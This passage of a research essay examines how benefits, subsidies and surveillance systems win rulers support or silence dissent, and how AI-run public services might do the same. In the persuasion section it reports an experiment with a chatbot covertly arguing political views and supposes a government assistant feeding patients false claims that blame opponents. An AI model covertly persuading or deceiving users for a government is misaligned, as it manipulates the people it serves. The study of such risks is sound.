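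The fall in violence was brief. In 2010 violence rose in the villages with payments and fell in those without. A later abstract of the study, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence*, reports the initial fall for the programme's first nine months. Crost and colleagues suggest that goodwill towards the government may have faded once people got used to the money, though they can't rule out an equal effect in both years. Incidents were also rare. Villages averaged about 0.1 a year before the programme, or six or seven across 65 villages, so a handful of attacks could change the result.

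Fear of losing the payments may have contributed, as well as goodwill. An official described families in Basilan, another part of the country, in which women pressed their husbands to hand in their guns so that the payments would not stop.

Another Philippine programme, run by the same government department, made violence worse. It paid for small building projects that villagers chose at public meetings. Only municipalities above a certain level of poverty qualified, so *Aid under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2014) compares those that just qualified with those that just missed out, a method called regression discontinuity design. The municipalities that qualified had many more casualties, mostly from attacks that insurgents started while officials were still preparing the projects. The rebels seem to have feared that the programme would win people over, and a meeting or a half-built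 road is easier to attack than a payment into a bank account.

India's job guarantee produced a similar argument on a much larger scale. A 2005 law entitled every rural household to 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. The government introduced the scheme first in the poorest districts, many of which had a long-running Maoist insurgency. Each state was supposed to fill its quota of early districts from a poverty ranking, so districts just above and just below the cutoff were much alike.

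Khanna and Zimmermann's *Guns and butter?* (2017) compares them and estimates that the scheme led to about 914 more deaths in 368 more incidents over the following year. Police started more of the attacks, and the insurgents suffered most. There is also some evidence that insurgents attacked more civilians. Khanna and Zimmermann think the most likely reason is that villagers began to give the police more information, which led to raids and then to revenge on suspected informers. Few people had earned much from the scheme by then because of corruption and a shortage of jobs, so a believable promise may have been enough to change what villagers told the police.

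Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, found that the same scheme persistently reduced violence by giving farm workers other work when bad weather ruined the harvest and left them without wages. Workers without wages have less to lose by rebelling, as in the earlier model of revolt, so the job guarantee weakened the link between weather and conflict.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods. Khanna and Zimmermann measured the first year, when the police were exploiting new information, while Fetzer's results describe the scheme once it was established. A government that judged the job guarantee on its first year alone would have thought it a serious failure. Khanna and Zimmermann also mention research that found a long-run fall in violence, concentrated in Andhra Pradesh, which ran the scheme relatively well.

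### Television in East Germany

The best test of whether entertainment, the "circuses" in "bread and circuses", keeps people quiet comes from East Germany, where the entertainment came from West German television rather than the regime. Most East Germans could watch it, but people in and around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters, in a valley with poor reception. *Opium for the Masses* (2009), by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, uses this difference in reception because a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers would mislead. People who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch, whereas where they lived in relation to a transmitter had much less to do with their politics.

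Kern and Hainmueller compared where West German television could be received with surveys by East German researchers from the late 1980s. Watching it made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. People in the Dresden area, where most could not receive it, were also more likely to apply for permission to leave the country. This surprised many people who thought free news would undermine a dictatorship. Viewers mostly watched the Western channels for films, series and light entertainment, which made dull evenings more bearable.

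Dresden may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways, and people surveyed in a police state may not have answered frankly, although the applications to leave show the same pattern. The effect did not protect the government in a crisis. In the autumn of 1989 huge crowds marched in Dresden and also in Leipzig, where people could watch Western television, and within weeks the government had opened the Berlin Wall.

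### When benefits shrink

People often react more strongly to losing a benefit than to gaining one. Many Nigerians regarded cheap petrol as the only benefit they got from their country's oil. On 1 January 2012 the government ended its petrol subsidy without warning, and the price more than doubled, from 65 naira a litre to about 140. Unions called a general strike, and crowds protested in Lagos and other cities. Within about two weeks the government had brought the price back down to 97 naira.

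Iran's government has raised fuel prices in two different ways. In December 2010 it increased them several times over but first put cash into most households' bank accounts, and there was little unrest. In November 2019 it announced a rise of at least 50 per cent overnight. Protests broke out in dozens of cities, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The cash probably helped prevent unrest in 2010, but the government had also just crushed a large protest movement, so people had reason to be afraid.

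In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1919 and 2008. They counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions, and found more of them when governments cut spending. Tax rises had much less effect. The link between cuts and unrest remained after they allowed for economic growth, which they needed to do because a recession could cause both cuts and anger. For 1980 to 1995, they also knew what each demonstration was about, and only demonstrations against austerity rose with the cuts. The link was broadly similar in democracies and autocracies.

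Evidence that cutting a benefit causes protest doesn't prove that the benefit had prevented any. Nigerians might have been just as quiet if petrol had never been cheap. A ruler who introduces a popular benefit may gain a few calm months and then have to pay for it indefinitely, because stopping would leave him worse off than if he had never started. Saudi Arabia's enormous promises in 2011 carried this risk because they raised citizens' expectations for leaner years.

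### Which conditions AI services would meet

The programmes differed in who could get the benefit, whether people had a right to it, and how well organised the opposition was. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so any pattern is only suggestive.

| Benefit | Who received it | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German health insurance | Industrial workers, by law | Strong socialist party | More votes for a less radical party |
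| Targeted Dibao | People whom officials saw as a risk | Scattered petitioners | More welfare protests; deterred some closely watched people |
| Philippine cash payments | Poor families, under published conditions | Armed rebels | Less violence, mainly in the first year |
| Philippine building projects | Poor municipalities | Armed rebels | More casualties |
| Indian job guarantee | Any rural household, by law | Armed rebels | More deaths at first; later, less violence after bad harvests |
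| West German television | Anyone within range | None that the state allowed | More support for the regime, until 1989 |

An AI medical service open to everyone should avoid the envy that Dibao caused, because nobody has to watch an undeserving neighbour receive it. Its operator could still secretly favour some users. Chinese neighbourhoods post the names of Dibao recipients on public notice boards, but people can't see how long their neighbours waited for a video call. Secret favours might cause no resentment until somebody leaked them. After that, people might suspect political motives behind every delay, as many Chinese did after officials in Henan misused the Covid health codes.

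A free AI service also gives people less to bargain over than cash does. Veterans who get 100 yuan can demand 200, but a patient who can already consult an AI doctor at any hour has little reason to protest for more consultations, though she may still protest for a hospital bed. Unlike a pension, a free service doesn't build up a claim to future benefits, so a Salvadoran who has used DoctorSV for five years would lose nothing he had accrued if another party took over and kept the app running.

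The effect is likely to weaken as people get used to the service. The Philippine payments stayed the same while their apparent benefit shrank, and people may soon take an AI tutor for granted. This could take longer if the tutor improves noticeably every year. Falling computing costs would give governments less reason to cut the service, but a government could still run short of money. The IMF has suggested that Salvadorans pay to use DoctorSV, and a fee would take away a free service, much as the Nigerian government took away cheap petrol.

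A ruler should worry less about repeating Bismarck's experience if the opposition is weak. Germany's socialists could claim the insurance as their own idea and then help run it through the mutual funds. El Salvador's opposition has little power, and a centrally operated app has no local branch for a rival party to take over. In a country with strong parties and unions, opponents could say they had demanded free health care for years and would run it better.

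The evidence may apply most directly to entertainment. AI can produce films, games and conversation to suit each person's taste, which ought to hold people's attention at least as well as West German soap operas did. A government wouldn't need to design any of it for political ends. Judging by the East German evidence, people who are better entertained might complain less about their rulers in ordinary years but still join a revolt once it looked likely to succeed.

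The results on cash and jobs programmes apply least well to AI-run services, because those programmes gave people an income, which free AI services don't provide. A farm worker whose crop has failed, or a clerk replaced by software, could get excellent free advice about debt and still have no money to pay the debt.

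## Who gets the credit for a benefit

Bismarck's health insurance won votes for his socialist opponents, apparently because workers credited them with it. A service can keep people quiet even if they don't know who runs it, because people whose pain has stopped have one less reason to be angry. But to win their support, a government needs them to believe that it provided the service and that its rivals wouldn't have.

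Suppose a ministry pays for a free AI tutor, and a girl who uses it passes her maths exam. The ministry may still gain no support from her mother. She may thank the mayor, who handed out the tablets, or the company whose logo is on the screen, or she may simply be proud of her daughter for doing the work. If the whole town has used the tutor for years, she may thank nobody, just as hardly anyone thanks the government for tap water.

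In the Philippines, the national government ran the cash payments that briefly reduced rebel violence, but local politicians seem to have received the credit. Labonne (2012), in *The local electoral impacts of conditional cash transfers*, compared municipalities where every village got the payments with municipalities where only randomly chosen villages did. Where elections were competitive, the local incumbent's vote share was 26 percentage points higher with full coverage. An effect that large is probably partly due to chance, but it suggests that national leaders can't count on voters knowing who pays.

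### Cash transfers and votes

Uruguay provides the best evidence that a government can win support with a benefit. After a severe economic crisis in 2001 and 2002, the country introduced PANES, a temporary programme of cash payments to poor families. Families qualified if they scored below a cutoff on a poverty index, so *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compares families just above and just below the cutoff. Those that got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

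Recipients still favoured the government after the payments ended, so fear of losing the money can't be the whole explanation. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters who know little about politicians judge them by their policies. A woman who gets a payment may conclude that the government cares about people like her, and she has no reason to change her mind when a programme that was always temporary ends. The evidence comes from a survey, though, and recipients may express more support for the government to an interviewer than they show in the voting booth.

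Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, allowed a test with real votes. It paid mothers in poor villages about $35 a month, roughly a quarter of a poor rural household's income, if their children went to school and the family had regular medical check-ups. Its designers tried hard to keep politics out. They started it a month after an election, set up a new agency that bypassed state governors, and printed a notice on all programme material for recipients stating that no candidate could grant or withhold the benefit.

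The Mexican government chose at random which villages would join its cash transfer programme, Progresa, early. De La O (2013), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, used this to study the presidential election of 2000. In the villages that had joined early, turnout was 7 per cent higher and the ruling party's vote share 9 per cent higher. The opposition's share did not change, so De La O concluded that the programme had brought the party's own supporters to the polls without converting anyone. The ruling party still lost the presidency, after about 70 years in power, and the winners kept and expanded the programme.

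A later reanalysis did not confirm the result. Mexico publishes election results by precinct, so researchers have to work out which precinct each village belongs to. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) corrected the data, improved the statistical methods, and found that Progresa had no effect on support for the ruling party. In a supplementary appendix (2018), they located villages by coordinates instead of place names and again found no clear effect on turnout or votes.

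Imai and colleagues also ran a very large experiment of their own on Mexico's public health insurance, which is closer to an AI medical service than cash is. The insurance did not win votes for the ruling party either. They argue that voters have little reason to reward a government for a benefit when the government has no legal choice over who gets it and every major party voted for the law that set those rules.

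*Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, a study published by UNU-WIDER, used different methods and reached a similar conclusion. The Mexican programme brought incumbents no sizeable gain in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2012, and it lost them votes in 2006.

Comparing villages can miss gratitude that they all share. If people in villages still waiting to join expected to do so soon, they may have been as grateful as those already enrolled. But shared gratitude can't support De La O's finding, which was that the two groups voted differently.

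Elsewhere the effects look more positive. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* cites a 2021 review by Araújo that found such programmes generally helped incumbents, though studies that find no effect are less likely to get published. In Brazil, cash transfers won votes for the president's party in three elections in a row, according to PoliSciData's summary of a 2013 study by Cesar Zucco. The presidency changed parties during that period, and recipients rewarded whichever party held it. They did not come to identify with that party or vote for it in legislative elections.

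Brazil's experience suggests that a popular service may not keep people loyal to a ruler's party permanently. If the ruler loses office and the service continues, his successor may get the credit.

### A grant that helped the opposition

In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni's party has held power since 1986 and uses patronage to keep it. In 2006 his government invited groups of young people in the poor north to apply for grants to start trades such as carpentry and tailoring. Of 535 eligible groups, 265 chosen at random received nearly $400 per person, about a year's income for the average applicant. Four years later, recipients earned 38 per cent more than applicants who had not been chosen.

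*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) reports that recipients of aid from a Ugandan anti-poverty program were no more likely than unsuccessful applicants to support the ruling party, and slightly more likely to back the opposition. In the 2017 working paper, about 88 per cent of unsuccessful applicants said they had voted for President Museveni in 2011, against roughly 84 per cent of recipients. About 7 per cent of recipients had joined the opposition or campaigned for it, compared with about 4 per cent of unsuccessful applicants.

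Blattman and colleagues consider several explanations. Recipients may have credited somebody else, because the World Bank helped design the programme and lent the government the money for it. Most people credited the government, but many also credited foreign donors. Sharing the credit could explain why the ruling party gained nothing, but it hardly explains why the opposition gained. Another possible explanation is that recipients influenced one another's politics, since the grants went to groups of about 22 people.

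Blattman and colleagues favour financial independence as the explanation. A tailor who owns her sewing machine no longer needs favours from the local party, so she can campaign openly for the candidate she already preferred. This fits the finding that recipients' public behaviour changed while their opinions of the parties barely did. People who earned more were also more likely to support the opposition openly. But the explanation remains a plausible guess, because the researchers had designed the experiment to measure jobs and incomes, and they relied on what people said about their own voting.

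If this is right, a ruler should care about what kind of benefit he gives as well as who gets the credit. A recipient can turn a grant into tools and savings that she keeps. An AI doctor treats her but leaves her just as dependent on the people who run the clinic or the app. An AI tutor or business adviser could be riskier for the ruler, because it might help her earn a living without him.

Politicians can also take credit for benefits they had little to do with. The working paper mentions an experiment in Bangladesh by Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak, in which local politicians tried to associate themselves with foreign-funded charity projects. Citizens gave a politician some credit while his role was unclear, but none once they knew who had paid and how the charity had chosen recipients.

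This suggests that people have little reason to thank a politician for a service that applies the same published rules to everyone, as software easily can. Such a service may win him support only if he can make a legal entitlement look like a personal favour.

### How India's leaders brand benefits

India has gone furthest in combining automatic rules with personal credit. *When Does Welfare Win Votes in India?* (Singh 2024) reports that more than 300 programmes deliver benefits to nearly 950 million people. Officials often use household data to select recipients, confirm their identity by fingerprint or iris scan, and pay money straight into their bank accounts. Under the older system, a village politician or party worker often decided who got help and received much of the gratitude.

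In *Citizen vs Labharthi?* ("Citizen vs Beneficiary?", The India Forum, 2023), the policy researcher Yamini Aiyar calls the new arrangement "techno-patrimonial" welfare. In a patrimonial system, power comes from personal loyalty to a ruler. Aiyar says Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, the BJP, builds that loyalty in three ways.

Direct payments remove the middleman, so nobody local can claim to have arranged them. The government then puts Modi's picture on every scheme. Earlier laws treated welfare as a right that people could demand, but the party describes the benefits as the leader's generosity, for which citizens owe effort and trust. The Quint's *From 'Birthday Gift' to 'Diwali Gift'* describes how the government launched several schemes around Modi's 75th birthday.

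The choice of benefits also helps a government get credit. The economists Subramanian and Felman (2023) use the term "attributable tangibles" for cash, cooking gas, toilets, electricity, housing and water. A family knows exactly when it got a gas stove, but it can't see a slow improvement in teaching and may not know whom to thank for it.

Surveys suggest that the branding works. Aiyar reports that voters in earlier national elections had often credited state governments for welfare schemes, but in 2019 they were much more likely to credit Modi and the national government. It is less certain whether this credit produced votes. Singh reports that households with subsidised cooking gas were 4.6 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the BJP. That figure adjusts for some differences between households, but the gas was not assigned at random.

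Singh also ran experiments with thousands of Indian voters. People who heard about a welfare programme rated the government 11.4 points higher out of 100 than people who heard about unemployment, rising fuel prices and inequality. The gap is hard to interpret, because the bad news may have lowered one rating as much as the good news raised the other. Hearing that the government also used biometric checks and direct transfers to prevent fraud added only 1.9 points, so voters seem to care much more about getting a benefit than about how the government delivers it.

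Expensive benefits earned the government little more credit than cheap ones. News of a costly programme raised its rating by only about two points more than news of a cheap one. In the election survey, a $2,000 house had about the same political effect as subsidised gas, which costs $10 a cylinder. If this holds for other services, a government could get nearly as much credit for a cheap AI adviser as for a new clinic, and would have little political reason to build the clinic.

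Even in India, a party gets only limited credit for the benefits it provides. Singh interviewed 530 Dalits, members of the lowest castes, who had received houses under a national scheme. They were grateful to the BJP, but still thought local politicians from their own community were more likely to help them. Rival parties can also offer similar benefits. *Reframing the Cash Transfer Debate* (Aiyar, 2025) reports that fourteen states now spend about 0.6 per cent of GDP a year on cash payments that reach 34 per cent of women, and that no party will risk an election without promising such payments. When every party offers the money, voters can take it and choose between the parties on other grounds.

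### Trust in an efficient machine

An AI service can make a government look competent but also make people feel that nobody is listening to them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested both reactions in a preregistered experiment, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data. They asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it faster and more cheaply.

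Among people who read about efficient AI, average trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate gain. But their sense of losing control over important decisions also grew, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other participants read the same praise of AI followed by a warning. In one version, the tax authority had laid off so many experts that it could no longer find or correct the system's mistakes. The feeling of lost control then averaged 5.43, compared with 4.14 for human officials, and trust was lower than it was for human officials. Warnings that citizens couldn't challenge the system's decisions, or that nobody could understand them, had similar effects. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI, wins trust with quick results, and loses that trust as people learn what they have given up.

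The gain in trust may be due more to speed than to AI. The descriptions of human officials emphasized delays and mistakes, and one of the two trust questions asked whether the government made "quick and good decisions". A fairer comparison would have included a fast human office. The warnings were also dire, so they show how people might react to a scandal, not to ordinary use.

The basic description of the AI tax system mentioned no supplier, so the government could take all the credit. Real users might credit the supplier instead, though a president who presents a service himself, as Bukele did with DoctorSV, is more likely to be thanked than an anonymous ministry.

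A loss of perceived control may not be a failure for a ruler who wants quiet. In the Appalachian valley that Gaventa studied, a sense of powerlessness kept people from protesting. People who feel that machines make the decisions might get angry or might give up, and Wuttke and colleagues did not ask which.

### When the service can argue

A government can claim credit for a gas cylinder by putting the leader's picture on it. An AI assistant could also tell a pensioner who introduced her pension, explain why the last government never raised it, and reply to her doubts. Whether this would win her over depends partly on how persuasive such conversations are.

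AI is now better at written persuasion than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader tried to change a stranger's mind about a British policy in a written conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In a separate test, AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

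| Effect, compared with a chat about something else | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points out of 100 | 7.3 points |
| Shift 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, possibly zero |
| Extra donation from the £1 bonus | 21p | 7p |

The AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

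Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Of these, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some of these voters' existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

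The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which might be due to chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But people who gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject, and so saw its arguments more than twice as often, were no more persuaded. A sentence or two in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

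The timing also favoured the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. Many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on opinion disappears within months. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

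A government's benefits assistant would have far more chances than a general chatbot to credit the government, since every conversation is already about something the government provides. It could tell users at each payment that the money comes from the president's programme. Repeating this may not change anyone's view of the president, but it might determine who they think is paying, which is easier to change than a political opinion. None of these experiments tested that, and a printed notice or a picture might work nearly as well.

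Conversation would be more useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a patient who has waited three weeks for a scan asks the assistant why. She raised the subject and wants a full answer, so the exchange looks much more like the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points than like a covert aside. The assistant could make a dozen claims about an opposition-run city council's budget cuts, some of them false, and leave out the ministry's own mistakes. Her neighbours may tell her otherwise, but few will have the figures to hand.

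Too much political messaging would put people off. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users noticed even a restrained version, rated the chatbot as more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, likewise found that people in the United States and the United Kingdom judged political outreach more harshly when it aimed to persuade them and when it came through AI. A person who distrusts a commercial chatbot can switch to another, but a claimant may have to keep using the only system that pays her benefits, and might resent the government more each time it asked for her thanks.

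The company that supplies the model may also influence who gets the credit. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies that build persuasive models can decide which positions those models promote. A company could therefore stop its model from producing messages that praise a president or blame his opponents. A government could avoid that restriction by running a freely available model on its own computers. It would then control both the service and what people are told about who deserves credit for it.

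## How the threat of losing a service works

People who aren't grateful to a government for a service may still obey it if they are afraid of losing that service. Party machines, organisations that trade favours for votes, relied on that fear long before computers. The trade is hard to enforce where voting is secret, because a voter can take a bag of food and then vote as she likes.

Voters are supposed to monitor politicians and remove the bad ones. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) explains how a strong party machine reverses this by monitoring voters and punishing those who vote for another party. Its monitors are mostly neighbours, who know where a person works, what her parents thought of the party and whether she can look them in the eye on election day. A Peronist organiser in Argentina told Stokes's team what happened to a man she had helped and then suspected of voting for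 another party: "He's dead. He died, forever." She meant that he would get no more favours.

### When people give in

Suppose a woman relies on a service and is thinking of joining a march against the people who run it. Let d be the chance that they find out, and L what she would lose if they cut her off, allowing for the best alternative she could turn to. Let g be what marching is worth to her. She stays at home if

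dL > g

Suppose a citizen values marching in a protest at $50 (g) and would lose a service worth $200 to her (L) if the provider found out. If the provider has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, her expected loss is $20, so she marches. At 60 per cent, it is $120, so she stays at home. The threshold is 25 per cent, where her expected loss equals the $50 she gains from marching.

Now a charity opens a rival service that is nearly as good, so losing the original would cost her only $60. At 60 per cent her expected loss is $36, and she marches again. If L fell below $50, even a provider that caught every marcher couldn't deter her. But the rival has to be independent, because two apps that check the same blacklist would leave L at $200.

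Stokes's own model is a repeated game in which the party and the voter meet at every election, and the party permanently drops anyone it catches voting against it. L is then the value to her of all future favours, minus what she loses by continuing to vote against her own preference. When the relationship lasts, even weak monitoring can be enough to secure her vote. Suppose each election brings a favour worth $50, and she values the next one at 90 per cent of one today. With a 10 per cent chance of catching her, the party can buy her vote if voting her own way is worth less than about $24 to her. With a 50 per cent chance, the limit rises only to about $41.

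The threat of losing a service can't sway a voter who expects the party providing it to vanish after the election. In 1985 an unfamiliar party opened a soup kitchen in a working-class neighbourhood of Lima shortly before an election. Residents correctly predicted that it would close afterwards, so it didn't sway them. People would use an AI doctor or tutor for years, which is much more like dealing with a long-established party machine.

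### What a provider can see

Stokes used Argentina to test whether monitoring matters. Parties there printed their own ballots, and a voter could pick one up in the booth or take one from a party worker, who might then escort her to the polling station. Stokes estimated that a very poor voter who took her ballot from a party worker had a 13 per cent chance of getting a gift and admitting that it influenced her, compared with 7 per cent for one who found her ballot in the booth. Party workers may have given ballots mainly to people who already liked them, but Stokes replies that the workers said they concentrated on people who might waver.

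The threat also works only if people believe that someone is watching. In a survey of 2,000 Argentines in 2003, 37 per cent thought party workers could find out how their neighbours had voted, even though the ballot was secret.

Political machines have little reason to reward their most devoted voters, who would support them anyway. Among people who had received nothing from a party, 31 per cent rated the Peronists "very good", compared with 10 per cent of those who had received something. But nearly 60 per cent of recipients rated the Peronists "good", more than one would expect if the party were mainly buying support from people who leaned against it.

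Software could raise both d and L. One Peronist worker looked after about 40 voters with ten bags of food. An AI service could check on every user at once, and if it also handled a family's benefits, prescriptions and schooling, the family would have far more to lose. Stokes suggests that party machines prefer poor districts partly because monitors have to live among the people they watch, and middle-class monitors expect middle-class pay. Software costs the same in any neighbourhood, so it could monitor richer districts too, but L would stay low there because richer people could still pay for a private doctor.

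None of this lets a provider see how someone votes. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2021) sorts the ways political machines cope with that into four strategies. A party can buy votes, pay its own supporters to turn out, pay opponents to stay at home, or pay people who don't want to vote for it and might not vote at all. Whether someone voted is much easier to check than how they voted.

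### Venezuela's fatherland card

Venezuela's government built a digital system that could do this kind of checking. In 2017, as part of a $70 million "national security" effort, it hired the Chinese company ZTE to create a database and mobile payment system for an identity card, the *carnet de la patria* (fatherland card). The card sends data about its holder to government servers. According to a Reuters investigation republished in the Taipei Times (2018), the government increasingly tied the card to the subsidised food, health care and other programmes that most Venezuelans needed to survive.

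AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese-funded projects, says the card collects information on family members, spending habits and party membership. During the 2018 presidential election, the government promised a reward to voters who scanned their cards. *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*, written for the OAS, cites a December 2017 news story that said queues in Caracas were longer for checking the card than for voting.

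A scan of the card shows that someone turned up to vote but not whom she voted for, so the reward looks like an attempt to buy turnout. But a hungry voter might not trust that her vote is secret, because she showed the state a card linked to her food on the day she voted and can't know what else the database records.

AidData also reports that in 2021 the government restricted Covid vaccines to people with the card. People who refused the card then had more to lose, but opponents could carry it too. For the system to count as clientelism, officials would have to treat cardholders differently according to their politics. They had the data to do so, but proof that they cut people off because of how they voted is harder to find.

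The system has outlasted Nicolás Maduro, the president who introduced it. Under Delcy Rodríguez, the associated online platform, Patria, has paid emergency aid to families hit by two earthquakes (Lugo, 2026, *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026*). Patria also runs a housing plan that gives priority to health workers, firefighters, soldiers and police (Aray, 2026, *Sistema Patria activa plan de vivienda*). This priority list could be a way to keep the armed forces loyal or to thank the people who deal with disasters. A new government that inherits such a system can use it to control people as well as to help them, and citizens can't easily tell which it intends.

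### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, four small rural banks froze withdrawals, trapping as much as $1.5 billion, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, to demand their money, and officials there turned depositors' health codes red.

China's Covid apps gave each person a coloured code, and people needed a green one to travel or enter most public places. In June, depositors arrived at Zhengzhou's main railway station with green codes that turned red when they scanned in, as Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*. The authorities first suggested that a database glitch might be responsible.

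The city's party investigators soon found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, only 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. They blamed the decision on two officials in the city's epidemic prevention department, Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng lost his party title and his job, and Zhang was demoted. The investigators also disciplined three people whom the two had ordered to carry out the decision, including the head of a "stability maintenance" department and an employee of the city's big data bureau.

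By this account, five people were enough to restrict the movements of 1,317. The account may protect more senior people, since it says that Feng and Zhang acted without authorisation, and it doesn't explain how they got the banks' customer lists.

The Communist Party, not a court, imposed the punishments, and they didn't end the abuse. Sixth Tone reported the following month that depositors were still getting red codes. By 2024 Zhang was party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau, according to Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024).

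Under an automated threat, people keep a service if they behave, but officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of everyone on a list red before most of them had done anything. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives registered at her address had also turned red. A woman in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, got a red code without leaving home. Because staying quiet had not protected these people, they had less reason to do so in future.

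Many depositors also stood to gain a great deal from protesting, because they had lost their savings. On 10 July hundreds of them gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of the crowd. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying the smaller deposits. A threat that would silence someone with a mild complaint may do little to deter people trying to recover their life savings.

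### Singapore's open offer

In orderly, well-run Singapore, the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) has openly attached political conditions to benefits. Stokes includes the PAP among the political machines that face hardly any competition and cites Waikeung Tam's research on how it used housing services to win votes. About four in five Singaporeans live in state-built flats, and the government pays most of the cost of major upgrades. Before the 1997 election, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong said that the precincts that supported the PAP most strongly would get their upgrades first. Officials count votes by small district, so the party can see how a neighbourhood voted without knowing how any one resident did.

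This threat gives voters little reason to change their vote if they consider only their own expected gain. Suppose an upgrade is worth $10,000 to a household, and one vote has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding whether the precinct qualifies. Voting for the PAP is then worth $2 to a resident, and almost any political opinion would outweigh that. But people don't always vote on personal gain. They may want what is good for their block, or listen to neighbours who want a lift that stops on every floor.

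The PAP's share of the vote rose from 61 per cent in 1991 to 65 per cent in 1997, though we can't tell why from a single election. In 2006 the party offered upgrades worth 180 million Singapore dollars to Hougang and Potong Pasir, the two constituencies the opposition held, and both re-elected their opposition members.

Singapore's government made its threat openly, so no leak could embarrass it. Voters also knew what they would lose by supporting the opposition and could decide whether to accept that loss. A patient who suspects that an AI clinic serves government critics more slowly can't weigh the loss, because she doesn't know whether the clinic penalizes critics at all.

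Most residents of these flats own them on long leases, and the government doesn't evict people for how they vote. But a flat's comfort and value depend partly on repairs that only the state will pay for. Owning something gives people less independence when they rely on someone else to maintain it.

### Water tanks in Brazil

An experiment in north-eastern Brazil tested what happens when poor families get something a mayor can't take away. The region suffers from droughts, and many families ask local politicians for help. In the 2012 election year, 21 per cent of the people in the study asked a candidate for a personal favour. A third of the requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. Politicians granted about half of all requests.

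Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, describe this as informal insurance, in which people give a politician their vote and can then ask for medicine or a water delivery when they need it. Brazil's electronic voting keeps their choices secret, so people who want to keep this protection show their loyalty in public. Nearly half of the people in the survey put up a flag, wore a sticker or displayed a candidate's material at a rally, and they did so more often where the drought was worse. Anyone monitoring loyalty may therefore need little technology, because frightened people will supply the evidence themselves.

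Bobonis and colleagues worked with a Brazilian charity to build concrete cisterns that hold up to 16,000 litres of rainwater from a family's own roof. Each cost about $1,000. The researchers randomly chose 189 groups of neighbouring households to receive cisterns and 236 to receive nothing from the experiment. Electoral authorities assign every Brazilian voter to a particular voting machine. The researchers found out which machine each adult in the study used, so they could compare machines in the same building that served more or fewer people from the households chosen to receive cisterns.

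| Outcome | Effect of assignment to a cistern |
|---|---|
| Asked a politician for a personal favour | 3.0 percentage points lower, from 17.7% |
| Asked for a favour other than water | 2.7 points lower, from 14.6% |
| Asked for a favour, among people in regular contact with a politician | 10.9 points lower, from 28.5% |
| Voted for the incumbent mayor | 10.1 points lower |
| Turned out to vote | No clear change |

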